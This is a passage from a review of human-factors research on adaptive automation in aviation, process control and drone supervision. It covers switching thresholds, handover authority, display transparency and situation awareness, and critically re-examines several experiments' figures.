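The two experiments are hard to reconcile in detail because their tasks and kinds of help were so different. But the result from Reinerman-Jones and colleagues is more troubling for adaptive automation, since most systems switch help on when demand is high. In the inequality, *c* would be largest when the system usually acts.

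More recent work suggests that workload stays higher for some time after a task switches between manual and automatic control. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports this result from three experiments, each with 40 people, on a NASA simulation in which one person does several cockpit tasks at once. Rowan argues that both designers and computer models of operators need to account for this lasting increase.

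In *What to Automate*, Taylor and colleagues justify a short delay before each switch because several earlier studies had found that changing the level of automation briefly worsens performance, workload or awareness. The system should therefore wait until the new level of demand is reasonably certain to last, rather than disturb the operator for a brief peak.

They deliberately made their own delay three minutes, much longer than this argument requires. With a 30-second delay, operators would have had help for 92 percent of a typical hard period instead of half, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a short delay would work.

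Waiting longer between switches may also reduce performance. In the Tetris experiment, three minutes at one level cancelled the advantage of moving to automation, which suggests that *c* may grow with the time people have spent working in the old way. A rule that forces every period to be long would then reduce the number of transitions but increase *c* for each one. The experiment tested only two durations, so it cannot show which period length is best.

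### Thresholds and durations in a simulated operator

Testing dozens of timing rules on people would take many participants. Rusnock's 2013 dissertation, *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation Invoking And Revoking*, used a computer model of the operator instead. The simulated operator watches a ground robot's video for threats and a map for changes. Each activity adds to a workload score, and two activities that interfere with each other add an extra amount. The score can range from 0 to 80 but is mostly below 50. When it reaches the invoking threshold, the computer takes over the map task.

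Rusnock built the model with data from people who did these tasks without adaptive automation, and its predictions correlated well with their own workload ratings. But nobody used the adaptive system that the model simulates.

Rusnock tried invoking thresholds from 10 to 40 and found that nearly all the change came between 24 and 25. With many people to check in the video, for example, average workload was 20.55 without automation, 16.63 with a threshold of 24 and 18.75 with a threshold of 25. The jump probably occurs because the simulated workload moves in steps as activities start and stop, so raising the threshold matters only when it passes a workload total that occurs often. Human workload probably changes more smoothly, so the jump may be a product of the model.

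Rusnock then kept the invoking threshold at 24 and compared two ways of ending the help. In one, the help stayed on for a fixed time before the system checked whether it was still needed. In the other, the system checked ten times a second and ended the help when workload fell below a revoking threshold. The table gives the results for a medium rate of map changes:

| When the help can end | Average workload |
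|---|---|
| No automation | 14.27 |
| After 1 second | 8.94 |
| After 5 seconds | 6.83 |
| After 10 seconds | 6.19 |
| After 30 seconds | 4.98 |
| When workload is below 5 | 9.71 |
| When workload is below 10 | 11.53 |
| When workload is below 22 | 11.48 |
| When workload is below 24 | 11.63 |

Longer fixed periods reduced workload, but most of the reduction came in the first ten seconds. Revoking thresholds from 10 to 22 gave practically the same results. In all six combinations of tasks and load, even the one-second period reduced workload more than the lowest revoking threshold did.

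The revoking thresholds probably had so little effect because the automation lowered the measurement that controlled it. When the computer takes over the map, the score immediately stops including the work of watching it. If the score then drops below 10, a revoking threshold of 10 has the same effect as one of 22. The gap between the two thresholds therefore has to be wider than the drop in workload that the automation causes. In the earlier example, a gap of ten points would be too narrow if the automation lowered workload by 15. A reading of 61 would drop to 46, the automation would switch off, the reading would return to 61, and the cycle would begin again.

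Rusnock concludes that fixed durations are better for reducing workload and revoking thresholds are better for preserving situation awareness. The second conclusion is partly true by definition. One of the two measures of awareness was the share of time the operator spent monitoring the map, excluding time when the automation was on, so it must fall the longer the computer handles the map. The other was the percentage of map changes the operator identified, which also excludes changes handled by the computer. Neither measures whether the operator understands the situation.

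A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out the effort of noticing a switch or getting back into a task. Its four timing variables cover only the invoking threshold, the revoking threshold, how often the system checks workload, and how long the help lasts. As a result, one second of help can look worthwhile, although a real operator would hardly have time to realise that it had begun. Including the effort of switching would make short periods look worse and could move the best duration well beyond ten seconds.

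### Helping before the overload

If the system could predict a peak in workload, it could switch before the operator became too busy to cope with the change, and help would be ready when the peak began. If Reinerman-Jones and colleagues are right about the effect of load, the transition would also be less disruptive, because demand would still be low.

Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, investigated whether changes in workload can be predicted over a few seconds. Participants looked after three, five or seven simulated drones that were steadily running out of fuel. They moved the mouse over a drone to check its fuel and clicked to refuel it. As a secondary task to measure workload, they pressed a foot pedal whenever they felt a buzzer, which went off every three to five seconds.

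The researchers then tried to predict responses to the buzzer from what had just happened in the main task. They tested the predictions on people whose data they had not used to build the model. Knowing only that an event such as a refuelling had occurred helped little. Measures of how well participants were keeping track of the fuel levels predicted responses much better. Boehm and colleagues conclude that workload changes within seconds in response to recent events, and that a system could learn to follow it. The system would need the buzzer only while it was learning, so operators would not have to put up with it at work.

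No automation acted on these predictions, and how much they would improve adaptive automation is unclear. A peak that lasts a few seconds is too short to justify a disruptive transition, however accurately the system predicts it. In the example above, the help had to last at least 25 seconds. Such short-range predictions may be more useful for help that hardly disturbs the operator, such as holding back a routine message until a busy moment has passed.

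*Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller decision making* describes a system that assesses the quality of each decision a controller makes, so that it can offer support before workload rises. This makes sense if a poor decision now creates extra work later. In an experiment with people, the support improved efficiency and safety compared with manual control, but that comparison doesn't show that offering support early was better than offering it later.

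Heard and colleagues' system predicts further ahead, using the last three workload estimates to forecast performance over the next minute. With the numbers used here, a minute is long enough for a switch to produce a net benefit. But a forecast of poor performance does not show that switching would improve it. Stevens, Fisher and Frame (2023), in *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, propose using models of human thinking to predict what would happen if the system took a task away from someone. In principle, such a model could compare the next minute with and without the switch, as the inequality requires. It would also have to include the transition's effect on performance, or it would have the same weakness as Rusnock's simulation.

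### Timing values without experimental support

Designers have little evidence to guide their choice of threshold values. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support for Air Traffic Control* points out that few studies mention how they set the triggering threshold. Those that do may compare the measurement with periods that operators are known to find demanding, or run a baseline experiment. The drone experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues showed that a baseline doesn't guarantee a good choice, since nearly everyone fell below the threshold. A badly chosen threshold also affects how often the system switches, and so how much disturbance operators face.

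Several other values still lack support from experiments on people:

- **The gap between the thresholds.** Heard and colleagues based 0.70 and 0.85 on performance data from earlier work, but did not test other pairs.
- **The number of successive readings.** Montgomery's results favour waiting for a continued change, but they do not show that three readings are better than two or five.
- **The delay before a switch.** Taylor and colleagues give a good reason for a slight delay without establishing how long it should be.
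- **The minimum duration of help.** The levelling off after ten seconds comes from a simulation in which transitions are free.
- **The maximum number of switches.** Heard and colleagues describe how often to switch as an open question, since frequent changes may raise workload and rare ones may not improve performance.

The most important missing value is how much a transition harms performance, because the minimum duration depends on it. An experiment could measure this harm by comparing operators' errors just after the automation comes on with their errors at the same point in the task when it has been on throughout. Repeating the comparison for the return to manual control, at high and low load, would give designers a value of *c* for each case, which they could use to calculate how long the automation should stay on.

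## Who decides on a switch, and what the operator is told

How much harm a transition does probably depends on how it happens. A pilot who presses a button to hand over the radio knows that a change is coming and why, but deciding takes attention. If the automation takes over the radio without warning, the pilot has nothing to decide but may need several seconds to work out what has happened.

### From command to takeover

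Designers can choose among four main arrangements, which differ in who starts the change and what happens if the operator does not respond:

| Arrangement | Who starts the change | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Operator | Nothing changes |
| Proposal with consent | Machine | Nothing changes |
| Action with a veto | Machine | The change goes ahead after a time limit |
| Action without a veto | Machine | The change goes ahead at once |

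The first is adaptable automation. In the other three the machine initiates the switch, though with consent the operator still confirms every handover. The steps resemble those on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, but that scale describes authority over the task itself, which can be separate from authority over the switch. For example, a pilot may have full control over when to engage an autopilot that then steers without further approval, while an adaptive system may switch on an aid without the operator's approval even though the aid only makes suggestions.

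Requiring the operator's consent before the automation acts suits processes that can be delayed until the operator decides. O'Hara and Higgins describe two examples from nuclear plant design. In one, the automation monitors the reactor's boron concentration and recommends an action when the level needs to change. The operator can accept, modify or reject the recommendation. In the other, the automation runs one sequence of a plant startup and then stops at a checkpoint, where the operators verify the result before they start the next sequence.

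Consent and veto differ only when the operator does not answer, and an overloaded operator is the least likely to answer. That operator gets help under a veto system but not under a consent system. However, a veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. If an operator needs six seconds to notice a prompt and decide, a five-second limit is too short.

When the machine gives work back, an operator who does not respond may not have noticed, and nobody would then be doing the task. A cautious designer might therefore let the machine take over a function unless the operator objects, but return it only when the operator agrees.

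### The effort of choosing

The main argument for machine switching, made by Rouse in 1988, is that people who most need help have the least attention left to ask for it. O'Hara and Higgins add that operators sometimes skip optional actions of this kind to keep their workload down. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about pilots, for whom adjusting the automation is one more task when they already have too many.

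*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) tested the two arrangements in a pair of experiments. Participants did three flight-related tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, and watching for failures in an automated system. Only the tracking task switched between manual and automatic.

In the first experiment, the students' own EEG engagement index controlled the switching for 20 of the 40 students, and the other 20 were yoked to them. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, unlike in the yoked tracking experiment from 2003, where people did better with their own signals. The one benefit of using their own signals was better situation awareness, which appeared only among students whose attitudes made them prone to complacency about automation. This result is tentative because the researchers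 had also divided the students by the reliability of the system they were watching, which left only five students in each combination if the groups were equal.

In the second experiment, half the participants pressed a button to automate the tracking task for ten seconds. The other half had no button and were again yoked, so they received the same automation. Those with the button did worse on the resource management task and reported a higher workload. Because the automation was identical, the difference between the groups is a fairly clean measure of the effort of choosing. Being able to time the help to suit themselves did not make up for that effort.

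The design made choosing unusually laborious, however. The help always ended after ten seconds, so each press had little time to be worth the effort, and a participant who wanted a minute of uninterrupted help had to press the button six times. A switch that stays where the operator puts it should take much less effort. Participants who pressed the button more often also did worse at tracking and reported more workload, but this may only mean that people who were struggling asked for more help.

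Bailey and colleagues compared the button group with the EEG group from the first experiment. The only significant difference was in workload, which was higher with the button. The researchers had expected the EEG system to improve performance too. This comparison is weaker than the yoked ones because the two groups came from separate experiments.

Another possible weakness of an adaptable system is that people may leave the automation off. Bailey and colleagues cite work by Lee and Moray (1992) and Riley (1994) in which operators strongly preferred to keep manual control even when they could have automated the task.

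### The surprise of not choosing

In a later experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012), which O'Hara and Higgins summarise, students supervised several autonomous vehicles, analysing images, detecting targets and planning routes with a low, medium or high level of automation. Either the students changed the level themselves, or the system changed it according to their performance. Students performed better and felt more confident when they made the changes, but their workload was higher.

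Kidwell and colleagues suggest that making the decisions kept the students involved and made the system more predictable. Another explanation is that the performance trigger was poor. The similar triggers that Calhoun's group tested often failed to reflect how well people were coping, and an operator could do better than that without excellent judgement. Each comparison tests only one trigger against one control, so Bailey's and Kidwell's results may not hold for other systems.

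Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) compared adaptable automation with two adaptive versions, one triggered by events and one by performance. Their 36 participants ran a simulated process plant for four hours, partly in noise. None of the three produced clearly better performance. Participants who ordered their own changes managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups, whereas Bailey and colleagues found the opposite for workload. Sauer's participants had three hours of training and controlled a slower process than Bailey's, so choosing a level may have burdened them less.

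In 2013 Sauer, Nickel and Wastell compared adaptable automation with three fixed levels on a similar task. Participants chose more automation in noise than in quiet. The experiment had no adaptive group, but it suggests that people can recognise when they need more help and ask for it, at least when strain builds up slowly.

Calhoun, one of Kidwell's co-authors, argues in a 2022 article, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, that designers should leave changes in the automation to the operator. One good reason for this view is that operators often know things that the trigger does not measure.

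Shaw and colleagues (2010) found that students did better with more levels of automation to choose from. The students used unarmed drones to identify hostile targets and an armed one to attack them. In the manual condition, they set every waypoint and aimed and launched the weapons themselves. In the second condition, they could also start a script, such as one for targeting, which the drones carried out automatically. In the third, they could also choose full autonomy, in which they only had to approve each weapons launch.

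When an event occurred that the automation couldn't handle, the students took manual control of the part of the mission it affected and increased the automation of everything else. A trigger based on total load could have detected that they were busy, but not which part of the mission needed a human. Having more levels of automation did not significantly change how long they took to deal with the event. No group had machine-ordered switching, and the conditions with more choice also had more automation available, so the experiment can't show that choice itself improved performance.

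Scripts also reduce the effort of choosing, because one command starts many actions. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a company that studied interfaces for unmanned vehicles, describes this approach as delegation. The operator chooses when to assign work to the automation and does so in a shared vocabulary, much as a supervisor would with a subordinate. A good delegation interface could weaken Rouse's objection considerably, though it can't help an operator who is too busy to give even one command.

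### Letting both of them switch

The operator and the machine can also share the authority to switch. In another experiment that O'Hara and Higgins review, Li and colleagues (2013) had students move a simulated robot arm to a specified position. The students planned its path, selected and adjusted cameras, and steered with hand controllers. The automation could help them avoid collisions and follow the path, either by guiding them or by taking control.

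The researchers compared four arrangements: fixed automation, changes ordered by the student, changes triggered by performance, and a mixture in which the student could order changes and override the machine's. The mixture generally gave the best performance and the lowest workload, and students preferred it to the other three. They preferred ordering changes themselves to having performance trigger them, because they felt more in control and because the triggered changes were occasionally unexpected and confusing.

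These results address both objections fairly well, because students could still get help when they were too busy to ask and could refuse help they didn't want. The mixture also gave students two ways to get help instead of one, so they may simply have got more help or got it sooner.

An override is especially useful when the trigger relies on a measurement of the operator's state. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* distinguishes four claims that designers can easily run together:

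- the measurement is credible;
- it identifies a particular psychological state;
- that state will lead to harm in the task;
- intervening is justified.

The sensor's accuracy, the pilot's strain and the pilot's need for help each require separate evidence. A heart-rate sensor may be accurate while the pilot is merely excited, and a pilot under real strain may still be handling the situation well. Asking for consent before a switch lets the pilot correct such errors. This works less well if the strain has also impaired the pilot's judgement about needing help, as overload may do.

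### When the operator fails to act, or acts wrongly

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue for machine authority when there is no time to ask the operator. They use the term "co-agency" for an arrangement in which either the operator or the system can start a change. In their scheme, a machine that detects a missing response (an alpha error) or a wrong one (a beta error) can warn the operator, and then act if the operator doesn't respond.

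To correct an alpha error, the machine has to detect that something needs doing and that the operator has not done it. If it is wrong, it performs an unnecessary action. Correcting a beta error requires the machine to determine that the operator's own action is wrong, and a mistake here stops the operator from doing the right thing. For example, a driver who swerves towards another car may have seen a child in the road that the system missed.

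A simple calculation shows how sure the machine should be. Of the actions it classifies as wrong, let *p* be the proportion that really are wrong. Let *H* be the harm of letting a wrong action through and *B* the harm of blocking a right one. Overriding the operator then does less harm on average than doing nothing if:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*). Suppose a collision is 20 times as harmful as a needless block. Overriding is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 21 of these actions, about 5 percent, really are wrong. This explains why a system may reasonably overrule people even if it is usually mistaken when it does so. But if *B* is also large, as with the child in the road, the required proportion rises quickly. When the two harms are equal, the machine has to be right more than half the time.

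The calculation compares overriding with doing nothing, but a warning is another option. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken override, so a warning is better when the operator still has time to act on it. In Itoh and Inagaki's driving simulator, however, taking over the steering worked better than the two milder responses. Drivers considered all three acceptable but rated the takeover lowest. O'Hara and Higgins infer that the drivers disliked having the system override their decisions.

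This supports Inagaki and Sheridan's expectation that people more readily accept a machine doing what they failed to do than a machine stopping what they want to do. Drivers' annoyance is not a good reason to give up the protection, since it is momentary and avoiding a crash matters more. But low acceptance matters if drivers can turn the system off or if they start to fight the steering wheel. Itoh and Inagaki tested only beta errors, so the experiment can't show how much more drivers would have liked help with an alpha error.

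### What to say about a switch

The operator needs to know about a switch, whoever orders it. *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* states that operators must both detect a change of mode and understand it. Otherwise, operator and robot may end up working against each other. A message that the autopilot is on lets the pilot detect the change, but to understand it, the pilot may also need to know what the autopilot is controlling, why it came on and what it will do next.

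Transparency is the usual name for how much of this the interface shows. Vogl and colleagues' 2024 review, written at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, recommends that automation explain its decisions to pilots, particularly during handovers. It also recommends clear signals of when and why control is being transferred, and ample warning before it returns to the pilot. If the automation is failing, however, there may be no time for ample warning.

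Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report several Air Force experiments that show why such information matters. In one, participants planned routes for one or three drones at three levels of automation. They took longest when automation was high, because they spent time checking suggestions from an imperfect aid. They might have checked the suggestions faster if the aid had shown its reasons.

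In a second experiment, participants first assigned new imaging tasks to drones and then changed the drones' routes. They completed both steps faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. In a follow-up with more and harder tasks, participants again did better with similar levels, and there was further evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is doing. An adaptive system that raises the automation level of one task but not the next would create the same mismatch, probably at a busy moment. The display therefore has to show the current level of every task, not just announce the latest change.

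Another Air Force experiment showed a benefit from guiding people through a change. Participants switched from one drone's camera to another's in a different place. The view either changed instantly or flew out from the first location and into the second through synthetic images. In the fully automatic version, participants looked down on the new area for two seconds before a five-second descent. In the semi-automatic version, they could look around from above for as long as they liked before starting the descent.

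The transition helped participants decide how to move the second camera, even though it delayed the view by several seconds. The results also suggested that participants should control the overhead view themselves. Ruff and Calhoun point out that a longer automatic pause might have worked as well, so the advantage may have come from having more time to look rather than from having control.

### Voluntary or forced, transparent or opaque

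The Army laboratory then tested its own advice in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied both the method of handover and the transparency of the display in one experiment with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop simulation of cockpit work:

- press a button when a warning light came on, before it went off after five seconds;
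- change radio settings on hearing their own call sign;
- use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target;
- operate pumps to keep two draining fuel tanks near a set level.

The automation could take over any of the four tasks. The researchers designed it to score 85 percent on tracking and about 80 percent on the others, which they describe as similar to a novice's performance or slightly better.

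A workload model determined when to offer or impose help. It used IMPRINT, a program developed for the US Army that estimates workload from the interference between simultaneous tasks. The researchers had modelled all 192 combinations of task states and given each a workload score. During the session, the software tracked the score over the previous ten seconds and projected it five seconds ahead, which was possible because the script already contained every event. When the score crossed the upper threshold, the software selected the task whose automation would reduce workload most. When the score fell below the lower threshold, it selected a task to return to the operator.

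With voluntary handovers, the switch for the selected task turned red to suggest automating it or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. With forced handovers, the software made the change itself and the aviator couldn't undo it. The opaque display had only the switches. The transparent display added a panel that showed the estimated workload and both thresholds, and gave aviators some control over how the software made its decisions.

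Every aviator worked for ten minutes in each of the four combinations. The researchers measured the aviators' situation awareness with freeze-and-query tests. They also recorded heart activity, pupil size and eye movements, and collected ratings of workload and trust.

In this study, the transparent display increased workload (p = 0.002) and reduced situation awareness (p = 0.005). Voluntary handovers improved awareness (p < 0.001) and trust (p = 0.002) but did not significantly change workload. The study therefore recommends voluntary handovers with an opaque display as the default in Army aircraft, with explanations given in training or on request and forced handovers reserved for emergencies.

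### Do the figures support the recommendation?

The averages that Vogl and colleagues report don't fit their conclusion about transparency. They reversed the signs of some scores in order to combine them with others. With the original signs restored, some of the averages are:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
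| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking time on fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |
| Rated trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

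When the researchers tested each of the ten workload measures separately, only multitasking efficiency and the warning light score differed significantly between displays. Both were better with the transparent display according to the paper's table, but the text states the opposite. The researchers had made these scores negative so that a higher number would always mean more workload, and they may have overlooked this when interpreting the results, or the signs in the table may be wrong. Either way, the aviators' own workload ratings were practically the same with both displays.

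The overall test doesn't resolve the contradiction. It combined the ten measures into statistical composites whose signs are arbitrary, so a significant result shows that the displays differed, but not that the transparent one was more demanding.

The awareness scores have a similar problem. The researchers correctly report that comprehension was lower with the transparent display. In their summary, they also credit the opaque display with better projection, but projection was much higher with the transparent display, averaging 0.63 against 0.29. This discrepancy doesn't involve reversed signs, and in their concluding section the researchers write that transparency supported projection.

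The loss of comprehension also came mostly from forced handovers, where the average fell from 0.70 with the opaque display to 0.57 with the transparent one. With voluntary handovers, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. The recommended combination therefore scored slightly higher on comprehension than the transparent, voluntary one, but lower on projection, multitasking and the radio task. These figures give a designer little reason to hide the panel.

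The case for voluntary handovers is stronger. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones, and the aviators also did significantly better on the radio task. But one comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and aviators who had operated the switches themselves had an obvious advantage in remembering this. Perception was significantly lower with voluntary handovers, perhaps because deciding on them took attention away from the instruments.

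The evidence on trust is that aviators spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated if the handover had been voluntary (p = 0.049). None of the other six trust measures, including the questionnaire ratings, differed significantly on its own. Looking at an automated task is also a sensible precaution when the automation scores only 80 percent. With voluntary handovers, aviators could choose which tasks to automate and when, so they may have avoided automating those they wanted to watch.

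### What the experiment leaves open

The design limits how far even the sound results apply. The trigger was a simulation with advance information about future events. It gave every aviator the same score for the same combination of tasks, so it responded to task load and not to the person. A real sensor would make more mistakes, and mistaken switches are presumably more annoying when the operator can't refuse them. More realistic conditions might therefore favour voluntary handovers even more strongly. On the other hand, a pilot in a real emergency may have no attention left for a switch that has turned red, and a desktop task with no danger can't reproduce this.

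Transparency took only one form, an always-visible side panel that also included extra controls. Any effect could come from the information, the controls or the additional area to look at. The opaque display also gave some information, since its switches still showed the suggestions. The comparison is therefore between a minimal display and a crowded one, and we can't tell from the results what would happen if the system briefly explained each switch as it happened.

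The researchers tested 27 outcomes for the effects of display, handover and their combination, which makes 81 tests on 24 people. They corrected for multiple testing within each group of measures, which reduces the risk of chance findings. But with so many outcomes, it is easy to find some that support a given explanation, and the contradictions about transparency show how much the conclusion depends on which outcomes one emphasizes.

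The experiment also had no manual or static condition, so it can't show that any of the four combinations was better than ordinary automation. The scores suggest that they might not have been. Automating all four tasks throughout would have given scores of about 80 percent on lights, radio and fuel and 85 percent on tracking, and none of the four combinations reached those figures on lights, radio or tracking. The researchers chose these reliability levels so that automating everything would not always be the best choice, but it would still have been a very good choice judged by the scores alone.

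### Where more information helped

A review by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) is more favourable to transparency. It covered 17 controlled experiments, mostly on people who responded to a machine's proposals or supervised its work. Transparency generally tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload, though results varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the information into the main display. Vogl and colleagues cite this review to support the risk that added information may do more harm than good, although its overall conclusion was positive.

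How well the information is integrated into the task display may explain much of the disagreement. Operators have to glance at a separate panel and interpret it, while the flight through synthetic images in the Air Force camera experiment put the information where participants were already looking. In Miller's thesis, a weighted trigger surprised participants less without any extra display, which suggests that the switching rule can help too.

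The designers of the NuScale plant planned to provide information in layers. An overview would show which automatic sequences are running and their progress, and the operator could open a separate page for details of the more complex ones. If a sequence failed, a red box would appear around its icon. O'Hara and Higgins describe this design but report no test of it. The design is close to the transparency on request that Vogl and colleagues recommend, and it avoids keeping a panel of reasons permanently on display. But operators have to notice that something needs explaining before they can ask about it, so the overview still has to make every switch hard to miss.

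## Effects on situation awareness

There are equally good arguments that adaptive automation should improve situation awareness and that it should reduce it. An operator can notice every change in automation and still lose track of the task.

Adaptive automation could improve situation awareness by freeing the operator's attention. An air traffic controller who no longer has to issue every landing clearance can look at the rest of the radar screen. If the automation turns on when traffic is heavy, it should keep overload from narrowing the controller's attention.

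The opposing argument is that operators are most aware of the tasks they do themselves. An operator who chooses an aircraft's route must first find out its speed and destination, but does not need to if a computer makes the choice. By this reasoning, operators would become less aware of a function once the machine takes it over. Adaptive automation also requires them to keep track of who is doing which task, because this changes with each switch, whereas with static automation they can learn it once.

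Both arguments could be right, because the first is mostly about what the operator still does and the second about what the operator has handed over. O'Hara and Higgins similarly suggest in their review that awareness may improve when operator and automation share a task, but may fall for tasks that the automation performs separately. If so, the result of an experiment will depend heavily on what the researchers ask about.

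### Knowing the situation and knowing the automation

A situation awareness test that combines questions about the traffic and the automation in one score can't distinguish between two problems. An air traffic controller might know where every aircraft is but wrongly believe that the computer will issue the next clearance. That controller needs a better display of the automation's state. Another might know that the computer is in charge but not where the aircraft are, and needs more involvement in managing the traffic.

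O'Hara and Higgins found that many studies do not specify which kind of awareness they measured, which they say made it harder to draw conclusions. For example, the comprehension score in the US Army experiment on handovers combined knowledge of the automation with knowledge of the flight.

Li and colleagues' robot arm experiment measured awareness of the automation's current configuration, but the review does not report those scores separately.

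A 2003 study by Ryser, which O'Hara and Higgins also describe, suggests that experiencing different levels of automation helps people understand it. Trainee operators ran a simulated methanol plant. One group trained mainly under manual control and another mainly with high automation. A third group, whose level varied between trials, understood the role of the automation best. But the level never changed during a trial, so these trainees did not have to notice a switch while busy with something else. Understanding what automation can do in general is also different from knowing what it is doing at a given moment.

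### Alternating manual and automated control

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004, sometimes cited as 2003) tried to separate the effect of how much of a task is automated from the effect of how long the automation is on. Participants tracked and eliminated moving targets on a screen, and monitored a gauge as a secondary task. Control of the target task alternated between manual and automated on a fixed schedule, with the automation on for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. They compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control.

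The dissertation *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which appears to report the same experiment, gives the number of participants as 30 and names five levels of automation. The names belong to a classification that Endsley and Kaber set out in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999):

- Batch processing: the person decides what to do and the computer carries it out.
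- Shared control: both can propose actions and carry them out, but the person chooses.
- Blended decision making: the computer proposes and selects an action, which the person can accept or replace, and then carries it out.
- Supervisory control: the computer does everything, but the person watches and can step in.
- Full automation: the computer does everything and the person can't step in.

Freeze-and-query tests measured awareness. The level of automation was the main influence on both awareness and target-task performance. Participants performed the target task best at the low level, batch processing, but had higher awareness at intermediate levels. The share of time under automation had little effect on either, but it was the main influence on rated workload and the gauge task. Participants monitored the gauge better the longer the automation was on.

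The gauge result supports the first argument, because automating one task left more attention for another. Kaber and Endsley treat gauge performance as a measure of spare capacity, but noticing that a pointer has moved is also a simple form of perception. In their drone study, Parasuraman and colleagues treated a very similar skill, noticing that an icon had moved, as a sign of awareness. Under that definition, Kaber and Endsley's participants became more aware of one part of their surroundings as the automation did more.

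The higher awareness at intermediate levels is harder to explain. According to a later paper from Kaber's group, awareness was better when the computer assisted with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. Assessing the computer's proposals may have made people consider targets they would otherwise have ignored. But they performed no better, and their workload was no lower.

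The level and schedule of automation also interacted. Batch processing gave the best performance of any level, and the longest automated periods gave the best performance of any schedule, but combining them did not give the best performance overall. A designer therefore can't choose the level from one experiment and the schedule from another. Kaber and Endsley conclude that intermediate levels and alternation are both useful, but for different purposes, and their results support only intermediate levels for situation awareness.

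### Why a fixed schedule is a poor test

In this experiment, automation came on according to a schedule, whether or not the participant needed help. O'Hara and Higgins therefore do not count such studies as tests of adaptive automation. They point out that a schedule can even reduce help just as workload rises, which is the opposite of what adaptive automation is meant to do.

If a participant is overloaded for 30 percent of a trial and automation is on for 40 percent of it, on a schedule unrelated to workload, the automation will on average cover only 40 percent of the overloaded time, or 12 percent of the trial. For another 28 percent of the trial, it will be on while the participant is coping. A perfect trigger could cover all the overload with automation on for only 30 percent of the trial.

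Kaber and Endsley found that scheduled alternation had little effect on awareness, but this doesn't show how a system triggered by workload would affect it. If awareness suffers mainly during overload, a study that uses a schedule will understate the benefit of adaptive automation. It may also understate the harm, because people can learn to expect switches at regular intervals, whereas switches triggered by workload tend to come when people are busy and least likely to notice them.

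### Less awareness during a reactor shutdown

Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) obtained a different result with another fixed schedule. In their experiment, which O'Hara and Higgins summarise, graduate students shut down a simulated nuclear reactor at one of five levels of automation. The levels differed in how much of the time the automation was fully in control, and ranged from students performing the tasks by hand with guidance from the system to a fully automatic shutdown. More automation generally led to better performance and lower workload, but poorer situation awareness.

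This is what the second argument predicts. It seems to contradict Kaber and Endsley's finding that time under automation hardly affected awareness, but the two experiments differed in how much the person did during automated time. Most of Kaber and Endsley's levels left the person some of the work. In batch processing, for example, the person still made every decision. Jou's students had nothing to decide while the automation was in full control, so more automated time meant less involvement.

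The shutdown experiment also shows why better performance is poor evidence of better awareness. The automation could complete the procedure correctly whether or not the student was following it. Because the students worked to a predetermined schedule, the experiment is better evidence about the amount of automation than about adapting it. Still, it suggests that a system that often responds to high workload by taking over a whole procedure will leave the operator knowing less about the plant.

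### Awareness and the stage of automation

Kaber's group later tested a triggered system in an air traffic task, with help at each of the four stages. *Situation awareness implications of adaptive automation for information processing* (Kaber, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports a pilot study and a main experiment, with eight participants each. *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the main experiment.

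The task was more complex than in the group's 2002 study. Aircraft approached two airports, each with two runways, and the participant could slow them down, hold them, or change their airport or runway to prevent conflicts. Performance on a gauge task again determined when help came on and went off. The four kinds of help were:

- Acquiring information: a line swept around the radar screen, and each aircraft it passed showed its route, speed, airport and runway for two seconds.
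- Analysing information: a table listed every aircraft's airport, runway, speed and distance, and marked those in conflict.
- Choosing an action: the computer recommended how to resolve each conflict.
- Carrying out the action: the control tower took over every aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre of the screen and prevented further conflicts.

The pilot study found no significant differences in awareness between the kinds of help. Freeze-and-query tests also revealed no differences in a similar experiment by Nunes (2003). One possible reason is that air traffic controllers remember the details of aircraft that currently need attention much better than those of other aircraft (Hauss and Eyferth, 2003), so a test that gives equal weight to all aircraft penalises controllers for prioritising sensibly.

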